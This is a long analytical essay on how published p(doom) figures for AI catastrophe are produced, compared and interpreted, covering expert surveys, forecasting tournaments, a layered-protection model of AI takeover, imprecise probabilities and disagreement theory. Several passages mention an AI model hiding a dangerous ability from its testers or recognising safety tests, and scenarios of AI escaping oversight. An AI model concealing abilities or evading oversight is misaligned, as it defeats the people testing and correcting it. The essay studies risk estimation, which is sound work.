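The 2022 tournament ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the researchers answered the 2023 survey when GPT-4 was a few months old. Whatever the resulting figures measured, they were relative to the evidence available then, which nobody should now use on its own.

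The 2023 survey is the largest, but its results reveal the least about the respondents' evidence. The mean answer to the third question was 14.4%, nearly three times the median, because a minority gave very high probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* takes the wide variation in its results as a sign that there is no strong evidence, understood by all experts, that makes such an outcome either certain or implausible. That seems right, but it doesn't show what evidence the respondents did have. Those who had thought more about AI risk seem to have given higher probabilities. The results don't show whether this is because they knew more, in which case the requirement of total evidence favours their answers, or because people who already feared AI spent more time thinking about it.

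Only 15% of the invited researchers took part, and their expertise was in building AI, not in forecasting. Their answers also depended on the form of the question. The survey asked most respondents to suppose that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad", with extinction as the example, was 9%. When the survey asked directly about extinction or disempowerment, without that supposition, the means were between 14% and 19%. Dividing 100% among five outcomes probably led people to put less on the last one, which is a likelier explanation for the difference than that weaker AI is the greater danger.

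The survey report describes a related experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was put. Their estimates were much lower if they first saw the odds of some other improbable events. Those odds are almost no evidence about AI, so at least one set of answers, and probably both, had little to do with what the graduates' evidence supported.

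*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that put an adapted version of one of the 2023 questions to the audience at a Harvard University event. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers. The report lists several possible causes of the difference. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger, the new question contained the word "unimpeded", people had to choose a band instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced a good deal in more than two years. Only the last is new evidence about AI, and the survey can't show how much of the difference it explains.

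The tournament did more to bring out forecasters' reasons, since participants argued with one another and wrote up their reasoning in teams. But the organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for the long-range questions they paid people partly for predicting other forecasters' answers. This gives a forecaster a reason to report what she expects others to think, even when her own evidence supports something else. The background material on AI also listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. A forecaster can legitimately treat other people's estimates as evidence, but if she moves towards 5% because of that list and then publishes 5% herself, she adds nothing to the evidence behind the first four, and a reader who counts hers as a fifth independent opinion counts the same evidence twice.

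The Forecasting Research Institute comes closest to stating the evidence its figures are relative to. Its survey described two scenarios. Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and under rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Each answer is therefore a probability given the respondent's own evidence plus the stipulated scenario. The median expert put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050 under slow progress, and at 1% and 5% under rapid progress.

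The Institute also collected written rationales. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress raises the risk, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would occur and lead to protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. A reader who has evidence on that point, such as a study of how governments responded to earlier industrial accidents, can now see which part of the disagreement it bears on.

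Even a survey this recent predates some relevant evidence. It closed on 10 June 2026, and two days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order is evidence about how quickly governments act, but none of the forecasters had it when they answered.

A standing panel makes it easier to see the effect of new evidence, because it can answer the same question twice. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's first repeated question, about AI's effect on society by 2040, which it had originally answered in the summer of 2025. If the same people give different answers a year later, differences in temperament can't explain the change. Comparing different groups is much less informative. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave a median of 12% for a catastrophe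 that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. In 2026, the Institute's experts gave a lower probability for the same death toll, even if progress is rapid. This doesn't show that four years of evidence have been reassuring, since the second group may have been less worried from the start.

Even with better questions, the median of a group's answers need not be the probability on anyone's evidence, or on the group's evidence as a whole, because the members have different evidence. Suppose three experts all start at 2%, and each privately learns one independent fact that is four times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Each will say 7.5%, so the median is 7.5%. But the three facts together multiply the odds by 64, from 1:49 to 64:49, so the probability on the experts' combined evidence is about 57%. Someone would have to ask the experts what they had learned to find that out.

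### An estimate that shows its reasoning

"AI Survival Stories", by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, offers an alternative to collecting bare probability estimates. It starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. It then describes four layers of protection, each of which is a way for one of the premises to be false, and gives reasons for doubting each layer.

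Scientific barriers may not stop the development of advanced AI, because companies are devoting enormous talent and money to it, and systems that reach roughly human ability could help to improve their successors. A ban on research would need the whole world to agree, even though every country has an interest in the benefits of advanced AI. Powerful systems may come into conflict with us over scarce resources, or because we try to control them. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years, since even small risks add up. If the chance of losing control were only 0.1% a year, it would reach about 63% over a thousand years.

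The paper then varies the layers' chances of success. The table shows five sets of these chances and the p(doom) that each produces.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Trusts safe goals most | Trusts a ban most | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific barriers | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Ban on research | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Safe goals | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
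| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| p(doom) | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

In the third column, for example, the chance that every layer fails is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216. The pessimist's p(doom) is more than six thousand times the strong optimist's, although their failure probabilities for each layer differ only by a factor of nine.

Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's position and conclude that the risk is significant. Their argument makes a low p(doom) harder to defend. Someone who sees a 50% chance that neither scientific barriers nor a ban will stop powerful AI must be 90% confident that at least one of the other two layers would then prevent catastrophe to keep her p(doom) down to 5%. If she can't say where that confidence comes from, she should revise at least one of these probabilities.

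The inputs, however, are illustrations. The paper explains why a worldwide ban would be hard to achieve, but the explanation does not favour a 20% chance of success over 10% or 30%. Readers can see the grounds and the arithmetic, but choosing inputs on those grounds is still a matter of judgement. The results are also probabilities of destruction over a few thousand years, so they are not directly comparable with survey answers for 2100.

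The method does give each piece of evidence a place in the calculation. The Institute's median expert thinks there is a 50% chance that a major government will restrict a first release on safety grounds by 2030. Someone who finds this encouraging might raise the chance of a successful ban in the third column from 20% to 40%, which would lower p(doom) from 21.6% to 16.2%. A critic could reply that delaying one product in one country is very different from banning research everywhere, and the two would then be disagreeing about a specific probability. Evidence that affects several layers needs more care. A model that hides its abilities from testers makes both safe goals and successful oversight look less likely. But the probability for oversight already assumes that safe goals have failed, so anyone who lowers both has to ask how much of this evidence that assumption already accounts for.

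The paper adds in a note that decision-makers may need the probability of doom given each safety strategy more than the overall figure. The overall figure depends partly on a guess about which strategy people will follow, and that guess doesn't help the people choosing the strategy.

### What to publish with a figure

Suppes was right that nobody can list all her evidence, and Jeffrey was right that some of it can't be put into words. But readers only need to know where a forecaster's evidence differs from their own, because they already share most of her evidence, just as everyone shares the evidence about coins.

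At a minimum, someone who publishes a p(doom) should define the event, give a deadline, and state any conditions, such as rapid progress or the absence of new laws. She should also give the cutoff date for her evidence, and disclose whether she used unpublished information, even if she can't reveal what it was, and whether she adjusted her number towards other people's. Finally, she should name the few considerations that most affected her estimate and, ideally, say how strongly each one did. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends that whenever policymakers ask for a probability, they also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. The answers would distinguish a forecaster with a great deal of evidence from one who gives the same number with almost none.

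Ann would then state her 2% roughly like this: "Given what researchers had published by the end of November 2026, and assuming nothing about the pace of progress, I put the probability that AI causes human extinction or equally severe and permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 2%. I have no inside information and did not adjust for other people's estimates. The strongest evidence for my low estimate is how often large software projects fall short of their promises, and the strongest evidence against it is that a model has hidden a dangerous ability from its testers." Ben could still think that this evidence supports 40%, but he would know what evidence Ann's estimate was based on.

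## When the evidence supports no exact number

Ann's statement gives the evidence behind her 2%, but not her reason for saying 2% rather than 1% or 4%. Keynes thought that more reflection often could not supply such a reason, because most evidence does not support its conclusion to any exact degree. He also thought that a probability does not show how much evidence it rests on. Having more evidence does not always make a probability more exact. If all we know about a draw is that black and white are equally likely, the probability of black is exactly 1/2, though we have very little evidence. Someone with a great deal of evidence may still be unable to give a number.

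### Probabilities without numbers

Keynes argued that an insurance premium gives at most a limit on a probability, because an underwriter only needs the premium to exceed the risk. He was answering the claim that every probability must be a number because underwriters at Lloyd's of London would quote a premium for almost any risk. In August 1912, Lloyd's charged 60% to insure against Woodrow Wilson becoming president, 30% for William Taft and 20% for Theodore Roosevelt. A broker who sold equal amounts of all three policies would gain 10% whichever of them won, without having any opinion about the election. When the ship Waratah disappeared off South Africa, the rate for reinsuring her varied between 75% and 83% as people found wreckage or remembered that another ship had once drifted safely for two months. Keynes thought these figures were partly arbitrary. The same doubt applies to Ramsey's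 method of measuring belief by bets, since a person who has to name a price will name one even if they have no exact degree of belief.

Keynes also denied that we can always say which of two probabilities is greater. Suppose three research teams each try to establish a general claim. One runs the most experiments, another varies the conditions most carefully, and the third tests a claim with wider scope. He saw no answer to which claim is the most probable. Similarly, if the barometer is high but the clouds are black, rain may be neither more probable than no rain, nor less probable, nor equally probable. It is then reasonable to decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella.

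Keynes compared probability to similarity. A book bound in red morocco leather resembles both a book in blue morocco and a book in red calf, but there may be no fact about which it resembles more. It resembles a book in blue calf less than either, because that book differs in both colour and leather. Similarly, we can rank some probabilities but not others. Adding a favourable fact to the evidence for a claim makes the claim more probable, whether or not its probability has a numerical value before or after. So we can say that a report of an AI's hidden ability made an AI catastrophe more probable, though there may be no answer to whether an AI catastrophe is more probable than an equally deadly pandemic.

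Keynes allowed that someone can fail to know a probability because she reasons badly from her evidence. He denied that new evidence could reveal that probability, since new evidence only gives her a new one. On his view, research on AI will not uncover an exact value for today's p(doom), though people often say it has one that nobody knows yet.

### Evidential weight

Suppose Carol and Dan both put p(doom) at 10%. Carol has spent an hour reading about AI, and Dan has studied it for ten years. His probability has gone up and down as he learned more, and it happens to be 10% now.

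Keynes would say that Dan's argument has more evidential weight than Carol's. Every relevant fact adds weight, even if it lowers the probability or its favourable and unfavourable parts cancel out. On the same evidence, the argument that there will be a catastrophe has the same weight as the argument that there won't. We can compare weights with confidence if one person's evidence includes all of the other's, as Dan's does if he has read everything Carol has. But if Dan has spent his ten years on computer science and a colleague has spent ten on the history of arms control, it may be impossible to say whose evidence has more weight.

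On Keynes's view, Dan's 10% is no more likely to be correct, because if both people have judged their evidence properly, each figure is correct for that person's evidence. Keynes was unsure whether the weight of evidence mattered much in practice, and could find no principle for deciding when to stop gathering evidence and act. Good's later work suggests stopping when the expected benefit of the next observation is worth less than the time and money it would take. But calculating that benefit requires probabilities, and Keynes thought we often lack exact ones.

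Defenders of exact credences can also describe the difference between Carol and Dan by how much new evidence would change their probabilities. Brian Skyrms and others point out that a probability with plenty of evidence behind it usually changes less. Say Carol thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that p(doom) is 19% if it is hard and 1% if it is easy. Dan has established that the difficulty is moderate, which for him makes p(doom) 10%. If a new finding is four times as probable if control is hard as if it is easy, Carol moves from 10% to 15.4%. Dan stays at 10% because he has already ruled out both possibilities.

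But more evidence can also make a probability easier to change. Suppose Dan's research has instead convinced him that p(doom) depends on whether people can learn to read a model's goals from its internal workings. He puts p(doom) at 46% if they can't and 1% if they can, and he thinks there is a 20% chance that they can't. His overall figure is still 10%, but a single discovery could raise it to 46%. Keynes noticed that new evidence about a measurement can similarly rule out the middle values and leave only the extremes. A policymaker may therefore want to ask an expert both how much evidence she has and what would change her mind.

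### Sets of probabilities

The usual modern way to represent an opinion that has no exact number is with a set of probability functions instead of a single one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains. We can think of the set as a committee whose members each have exact credences and conditionalize on new evidence when it arrives.

Suppose the committee's values for p(doom) range from Ann's 2% to Ben's 40%, and every member, like Ann and Ben, multiplies the odds of catastrophe by four after reading the report of a hidden ability. The values then range from 7.5% to 73%. If the report had instead been reassuring enough to divide everyone's odds by four, they would range from 0.5% to 14%.

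A set of probability functions gives Keynes's unrankable pairs of claims an exact form. One claim is more probable than another if every function in the set gives it a higher probability. If the functions disagree about the order, neither claim is more probable. The set also contains more information than the range of its values. Suppose the values of p(doom) run from 1% to 20% under slow AI progress and from 3% to 40% under rapid progress. These ranges overlap, but every function in the set may still give doom a higher probability under rapid progress. Kyburg's intervals are different because they come from known frequencies and do not always follow the rule of conditionalizing.

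The width of the range is an unreliable measure of evidential weight, meaning how much evidence there is. Each of the two updates adds a relevant report, but the alarming one widens the range and the reassuring one narrows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another case, in which two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased. Their testimony is evidence, but it need not narrow the range. Sets are therefore a better model of probabilities without exact values than of evidential weight.

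Ranges of probability can also make sense of some common choices. Daniel Ellsberg published a problem in 1961 in which an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If people simply maximise their expected winnings, no exact probabilities explain both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite. Someone whose probability for blue runs from 0 to 2/3 can reasonably prefer the bets whose odds she knows. But the same choices would also make sense for someone with exact credences who suspected that the person offering the bets had rigged the urn.

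### Learning that widens the range

The philosopher Roger White objects that, with sets of probabilities, evidence that seems irrelevant can turn an exact probability into a wide range. Suppose your committee's values for a claim X run from 10% to 90%. A friend who knows whether X is true writes "X" on one side of a fair coin and "not X" on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. She paints over the heads and tails markings and tosses the coin, and it lands with "X" facing up.

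Before you looked, every member gave heads a probability of 1/2. Now the coin shows heads only if X is true, so each member gives heads the same probability as X, and the range widens to 10% to 90%, an effect called dilation. The range would have been the same if "not X" had landed face up. You knew before looking that you would end up with this range, so it seems odd that you began with exactly 1/2.

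The reply is that seeing "X" is relevant to every member except one who gives X exactly 1/2. For example, a member certain of X would learn that the coin had landed heads. The two results also leave you with different opinions, even though the ranges are the same, because a member who moves to 90% on seeing "X" would have moved to 10% on seeing "not X". Safety tests can have a similar effect. If researchers can't tell whether a model's perfect score means that it is safe or that it recognises tests, the score may reasonably leave them less sure what to think than before.

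The reply explains the widening but does not make it harmless. Suppose you judge each bet by the lowest expected value that any credence function in your set gives it. You are offered a bet that wins £3 if the coin lands heads and loses £2 if it lands tails. Before looking at the coin, you value the bet at 50p. After looking, its lowest expected value is −£1.50, so you would refuse it. Under this rule, you should therefore pay up to 50p not to look, which Good's theorem rules out for someone with exact credences.

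### Starting from no opinion at all

If the committee's values for p(doom) run from 0 to 1 to represent complete uncertainty, no evidence short of proof will change the range. Members at 0 and 1 stay where they are, and after updating, every value in between is still held by some member. Even ten independent reports that together multiply the odds of catastrophe by a million would leave the range as it was.

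The statistician Peter Walley accepted this as a consequence of starting from complete ignorance, and pointed out that someone who starts with a slightly narrower range can learn. Susanna Rinard argues that the full range is never a reasonable opinion. If the committee starts between 1% and 99%, the ten reports move every member above 99.99%. Narrowing the range answers the objection, but the result depends on the endpoints. If the lowest member had started at one in a billion, the same reports would move her only to about 0.1%. Someone who uses a range still has the problem of choosing a prior, because they have to decide where the range begins and ends.

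### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a stranger who takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Elga agrees that it is very natural to give a range for the probability that the next object will be toothpaste. But he argues that a perfectly rational person would have an exact credence, because otherwise she could make a bad series of choices.

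Let H be the claim that it will rain tomorrow. You learn that someone will offer you bet A and, immediately afterwards, bet B.

| | Rain | No rain | Lowest and highest expected value if H is between 10% and 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 | −$5 to $12.50 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 | −$7.50 to $10 |
| Both | win $5 | win $5 | $5 |

With an exact credence, you would accept bet A if your credence were below 60% and bet B if it were above 40%, so you would always accept at least one. With a range from 10% to 80%, each bet looks optional, because you would expect to gain at some probabilities in the range and lose at others. You could then refuse both, even though accepting both would guarantee you $5. Someone with a wide range for p(doom) could make the same mistake by turning down an investment that pays only if AI is safe, and then a precaution that helps only if AI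 is dangerous.

Elga considers several rules that would prevent this. One is to bet as though your credence were the midpoint, 45%, but if the evidence justifies such exact betting odds, there is little reason to object to an exact credence. Another is to plan to accept B if you refuse A, but a person who cares only about money has the same reasons for and against B whether or not anyone has offered her A.

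*Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) concedes that a rule dismissed in the original paper works after all. Someone who always maximises her lowest expected value, and knows she will keep doing so, will accept both bets. She can foresee that if she refuses A, she will also refuse B and win nothing. If she accepts A, she will accept B too, because that turns a possible expected loss of $5 into a certain gain. But someone following this rule would also pay not to look at the coin in the earlier example.

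Others reject the demand itself. Jake Chandler shows that at least one theory of imprecise credences satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, and argues that Elga has given no reason to insist on the stronger one. Sarah Moss, in *Credal Dilemmas* (2014), treats our conflicting intuitions about such sequences as evidence for imprecise credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another reply, that the argument would also prove that any two goods can be compared in value, which seems too strong.

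Even if Elga is right about credences, his argument doesn't show that evidence always supports an exact number. He says that several exact credences might be reasonable on the same evidence. A follower of Keynes could agree that Ann needs an exact credence to make consistent choices and still deny that her evidence supports 2% over 3%.

### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants experts to report separately how much of their uncertainty comes from ignorance. For example, a study might find that AI models recommend using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Even with this exact frequency, experts wouldn't know how far leaders in a real crisis would follow such advice.

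Lohn illustrates the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one face in six has a star, so your Belief that the die will land on a star is 1/6. Up to four faces could have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The difference is your ignorance of the other three faces. Lohn writes this as a triplet [C, N, I], for certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

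If someone insists on a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star. In general, Lohn's formula is

p = C / (C + N).

Very different triplets can therefore give the same probability.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] (the die) | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |
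| [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |

An expert with the second triplet has no ignorance left and thinks the evidence is mostly against a catastrophe, while an expert with the third has hardly any evidence either way. Both would give a p(doom) of 25%, but a government would learn very different things from them. People can also have the same Belief and very different probabilities. Lohn uses figures of 0.1% and 25% for the two sides in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, and shows that both could have a Belief of only 0.05%. They would then disagree about how strong the evidence against a catastrophe is and how much they don't know.

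The 25% in the third row depends on the formula, which leaves out ignorance and so treats the unknown part as if it resembled the known part. If each unseen face of the die had an even chance of having a star, the probability of a star would be 42% instead of 33%. Carnap's c* would give 37%. If the expert with the third triplet divided her ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, she would get 49.9%.

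The quantity I resembles Keynes's description of weight as a balance between relevant knowledge and relevant ignorance, but Keynes didn't think people could usually measure weight. Lohn suggests asking an expert what fraction of the necessary information she has. She can answer a half for the die because exactly three of its six faces are left to see, but to give a fraction for AI, she would have to know how much there is to find out.

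### Combining experts

Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. Lohn shows that the combined result depends on how we treat the remaining 85% and 80%. If we treat both as ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe. The combined Belief is then the chance that at least one expert's evidence is good, 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%, and the Plausibility is 100%.

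If both experts assign the rest of their belief to no catastrophe, we multiply their figures for each outcome. That gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for no catastrophe. The other 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] for catastrophe, no catastrophe and ignorance. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other two numbers by their sum, 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0].

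Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who have read the same articles. This method takes the square root of the product of each pair of figures and rescales the results to add up to 1. If neither expert expressed any ignorance, the Belief would be about 17%. The same two experts can therefore produce a Belief of 3%, 4%, 17% or 32%.

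Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and varied results. Suppose one expert is 99% certain that the next AI disaster will come from terrorists and 1% certain that it will come from loss of control. Another is 99% certain of war and 1% certain of loss of control. Loss of control is the only cause both consider possible, so Dempster's rule makes it 100% certain. Yager's rule gives it 0.01% and treats the rest as ignorance.

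Someone who prefers single probabilities would also object that these rules leave out the prior. Dempster's rule turned 15% and 20% into 4% because it treats any figure below 50% as evidence against a catastrophe. But if both experts began at 10%, each has found evidence that a catastrophe is more likely. Combining their independent likelihood ratios with that prior gives about 28%.

A defender of single probabilities would add that exact probabilities can express ignorance if an expert reports several of them. If each unseen face of the die has an even chance of having a star, the probability of rolling a star is now 5/12. Turning over one more face will change it to 1/2 or 1/3. An expert on AI could say that her p(doom) is 25%, and that it would be 10% if a particular safety method worked and 60% if it failed. A government can use those numbers to decide whether to wait for the result,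 but it can't decide what to do from a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. Lohn grants that experts may be less accurate with his measures, since they have had more practice with probabilities, but his main aim is clearer communication. For making decisions, the defender has the better case, provided that experts can supply the conditional probabilities. But Keynes's doubts about exact numbers apply to the 10% and the 60% as much as to the 25%.

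## Should two people with the same evidence agree?

If the evidence about AI supports no exact number, perhaps Ann can say 2% and Ben 40% on the same evidence without either making a mistake. Uniqueness would rule this out. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, defines it as the thesis that, for any body of evidence and any claim, only one attitude to the claim is rational for someone with that evidence. For credences, this means that if Ann and Ben are both rational and have the same total evidence, they have the same p(doom). Permissivism is the denial of uniqueness, so it is true if uniqueness has even one exception.

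This makes permissivism easy to defend but not very informative. If some body of evidence allowed both 9% and 11%, uniqueness would be false, but that would not show that Ann and Ben's evidence allows both of their numbers, which are much further apart.

### Support and permission

Someone can believe in evidential probabilities and still reject uniqueness. An evidential probability is a degree of support, while uniqueness is a claim about which credences are rational, so it follows only if a rational credence must always equal the degree of support. An exam script might deserve exactly 62 marks, yet an examiner who gives it 60 and another who gives it 65 may both be competent. Similarly, the evidential probability of catastrophe might be 10%, while people who say 7% and 13% are both rational because human judgement is no more precise than that.

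On Keynes's view, the evidence may support only a range of probabilities. A defender of uniqueness will then say Ann and Ben should both adopt the whole range, while a permissivist may let each of them choose a number inside it.

But two examiners who gave the same script 20 and 90 could not both be competent, so for p(doom) it matters how far reasonable estimates can differ on the same evidence. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* objects that permissivists cannot explain when evidence permits more than one estimate, or how widely those estimates can vary. A permissivist who accepts both 2% and 40% as reasonable needs a reason to reject 0.01% and 99%.

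### Dinosaurs, elephants and ravens

The usual case for permissivism starts with examples. Palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and the philosopher Gideon Rosen thinks they can do so without being irrational. Alvin Goldman replies that two people rarely share all their evidence. Jurors hear the same testimony, but each has a lifetime of other experience that may bear on whom to believe.

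Schoenfield doubts that this explains every case. Palaeontologists get most of their relevant evidence from books and papers they can all read. If small differences in personal experience were enough to explain their disagreement, we could no longer say that a palaeontologist has more relevant evidence about dinosaurs than a philosopher who has visited more grocery stores in Ohio.

Her answer is convincing in the dinosaur case but less so for AI. Companies keep some of their test results secret, and experience with software projects or arms races is much more relevant to AI than experience with grocery stores is to dinosaurs. Goldman's explanation probably accounts for a good part of the disagreement over p(doom).

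Schoenfield also finds it mysterious what could make one credence uniquely correct. She has excellent evidence that there are more than three hundred elephants, but no principle of reasoning seems to pick out a single real number as the right credence. Uniqueness also implies that there is an exact number of black ravens, perhaps 28, that a person must see before it is rational to believe that all ravens are black. This is a good objection to exact numbers, but it gives Ann and Ben little support, because a vague boundary can still have cases clearly on either side of it.

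### White's pills

In 2005, Roger White, who also devised the coin example about widening ranges, gave the best-known argument for uniqueness. His argument applies to AI as follows.

1. Suppose that the evidence permits both the belief that AI will cause a catastrophe and the belief that it won't.
2. Then someone who assesses the evidence well is certain to reach a rational belief. But so is someone who takes one of two pills at random, where one pill produces the first belief and the other produces the second.
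3. If two methods are equally certain to produce a rational belief, neither is a better way of reaching the truth.
4. Assessing the evidence is a better way of reaching the truth than taking a random pill.
5. So the evidence does not permit both beliefs.

Schoenfield rejects the third premise. On her version of permissivism, what people should believe depends partly on their epistemic standards, which are their ways of forming opinions from evidence. A Bayesian's standards are their prior. Part of having standards is expecting them to lead to the truth, so people have a reason to use their own even if they grant that others are equally rational.

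We can check this for Ann and Ben with the penalty used earlier, the square of the difference between the announced probability and the truth.

| | Expected penalty for 2% | Expected penalty for 40% | Expected penalty for a random pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Ann's probabilities | 0.020 | 0.164 | 0.092 |
| On Ben's probabilities | 0.384 | 0.240 | 0.312 |

Each expects their own number to do best, so both would refuse the pill. Ann would also refuse a pill that changed her standards along with her credence, because she would judge it by her present standards.

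White can ask what reason Ann has to trust her standards over Ben's. Schoenfield admits that Ann has no reason independent of those standards, but thinks defenders of uniqueness are in the same position. They believe that only one set of standards is rational, and they also have to rely on their own standards to explain why that set is theirs.

The weakness of this arithmetic is that it works for any coherent credence. Someone who put p(doom) at 99.99% for no reason would also expect 99.99% to do best. Schoenfield's reply therefore shows that a permissivist can consistently prefer her own opinion, but it doesn't help to decide which standards are reasonable. It also weakens the connection between rationality and truth. Ann has to regard Ben's standards as equally rational but a much worse guide to what will happen, which makes it less clear why anyone should want a rational p(doom).

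Thomas Kelly also replied to White, in "Evidence Can Be Permissive". One of his arguments uses William James's point that we want both to believe truths and to avoid errors. People can reasonably differ over which matters more, so if the evidence makes a claim fairly probable, a bold person may believe it while a cautious person suspends judgement. This seems right about belief, but Ann and Ben are reporting credences. Two people who both put a catastrophe at 60% could differ over whether to say flatly that one is coming. That kind of difference wouldn't explain why Ann and Ben's credences are as far apart as 2% and 40%.

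### Aumann's theorem

Uniqueness and permissivism concern what people with the same evidence may think. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann asked what happens when people with different evidence learn each other's opinions. Suppose Ann and Ben have the same prior P, and each conditionalizes on something learned privately. Aumann proved that if their posteriors for a claim A are common knowledge, the posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that each knows both numbers, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

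The proof is short. Let M be the strongest claim that is common knowledge between them. M covers several things that Ann might have learned. Because her posterior is common knowledge, it must be the same number, a, whichever of them she learned. P(A | M) is an average of her posteriors in these cases, so

P(A | M) = a.

The same reasoning about Ben, whose posterior is b, gives P(A | M) = b. Hence a = b.

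For example, suppose Ann and Ben both start at 2%, and each privately reads a different alarming report. The reports are independent, and each multiplies the odds of catastrophe by four, so Ann and Ben both announce 7.5%. Ben knows Ann's prior, so he can infer that her evidence multiplied her odds by four, and he multiplies his own odds by four again. Ann does the same with his announcement. They both arrive at odds of 16 to 49, or about 25%, which is well above the 7.5% they each announced, although neither has described a report to the other.

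The proof uses the common prior when it treats P(A | M) as the same number for both people. Suppose instead that Ann starts at 2% and Ben at 40%, and that each knows the other's prior. They announce 7.5% and 73%, from which each can still infer what the other has learned. Ann then moves to 25% and Ben to 91%. They have now pooled their evidence and know exactly where they differ, but the theorem gives them no reason to move any closer.

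In their review *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Hanson and his fellow economist Tyler Cowen describe it as a robust result that honest truth-seekers with common priors should not knowingly disagree. People often knowingly disagree about AI, so either their priors differ or they don't meet the theorem's other conditions. For example, they may not conditionalize correctly, or may doubt that the other person does. A sceptic who thinks worried experts exaggerate will not treat their 20% estimate as a sign of evidence she lacks.

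### Where a prior comes from

A personalist can accept Aumann's theorem and reply that people have different priors. Hanson (2006) argues in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* that this reply commits people to odd beliefs about how they got their priors.

Imagine that a coin toss before Ann and Ben were born determined who would be hopeful and who would be gloomy. The hopeful one would have a prior of 2% for an AI catastrophe, and the gloomy one 40%. It landed heads, so Ann was hopeful. Hanson introduces a pre-prior, q, which describes her opinions about how people came to have their priors. He requires each possible prior to equal the pre-prior conditional on the facts about who received which prior. If D is a catastrophe, Ann's pre-prior must satisfy

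q(D | heads) = 0.02 and q(D | tails) = 0.40.

But if she thinks the coin had nothing to do with AI, these two probabilities must be equal. So Ann cannot meet Hanson's condition and keep her 2% if she also believes that she and Ben could just as easily have had each other's temperaments, however dangerous AI is. To do both, she would have to believe that she would have been gloomy only if AI were more dangerous. She would also have to deny that Ben's temperament indicated anything about the danger, except through its connection with hers.

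Hardly anyone would say this about their own temperament. If Hanson's condition is correct, people who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same prior. He later defended this conclusion in a blog post titled *Rationality Requires Common Priors*.

*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* explains the condition as a demand that a person treat the details of her creation like new evidence, and finds it interesting but not clearly right. Ann never had the pre-prior, since there was no Ann before her prior. The pre-prior would also need an origin, and if that origin must be justified too, the justification never ends. A strict personalist can reject the condition, because it does not follow from the probability axioms or from conditionalizing.

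Schoenfield reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Hanson. She considers someone who believes in God and learns that they would have been an atheist, on the same evidence, if they had grown up elsewhere. Schoenfield thinks this gives the believer no reason to doubt their reasoning if both communities would have given them rational standards. By contrast, if you learn that someone may have slipped you a drug that impairs your logic, you should lose confidence in your answer to a logic problem, because your reasoning may have been bad. By Schoenfield's argument, Ben need not lower his 40% on learning that he would have said 2% if he had gone to a different university.

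Her argument assumes that the case is permissive, which is the question at issue for p(doom). If Ben isn't sure that the evidence permits both numbers, learning that his university determined his answer gives him some reason to suspect that he reasoned badly. Hanson seems right at least that people should look into where a strong starting opinion came from. Ann has evidence she can share if she traces hers to twenty years of late software projects, but if it came from a cheerful family, it is hard to see why she should give it much weight.

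Even if Hanson's argument succeeded completely, it would not establish uniqueness, because two people can share a foolish prior. It would show that Ann and Ben should start from the same probability, but not whether that probability should be 0.2%, 6% or something else.

### Waiting for opinions to merge

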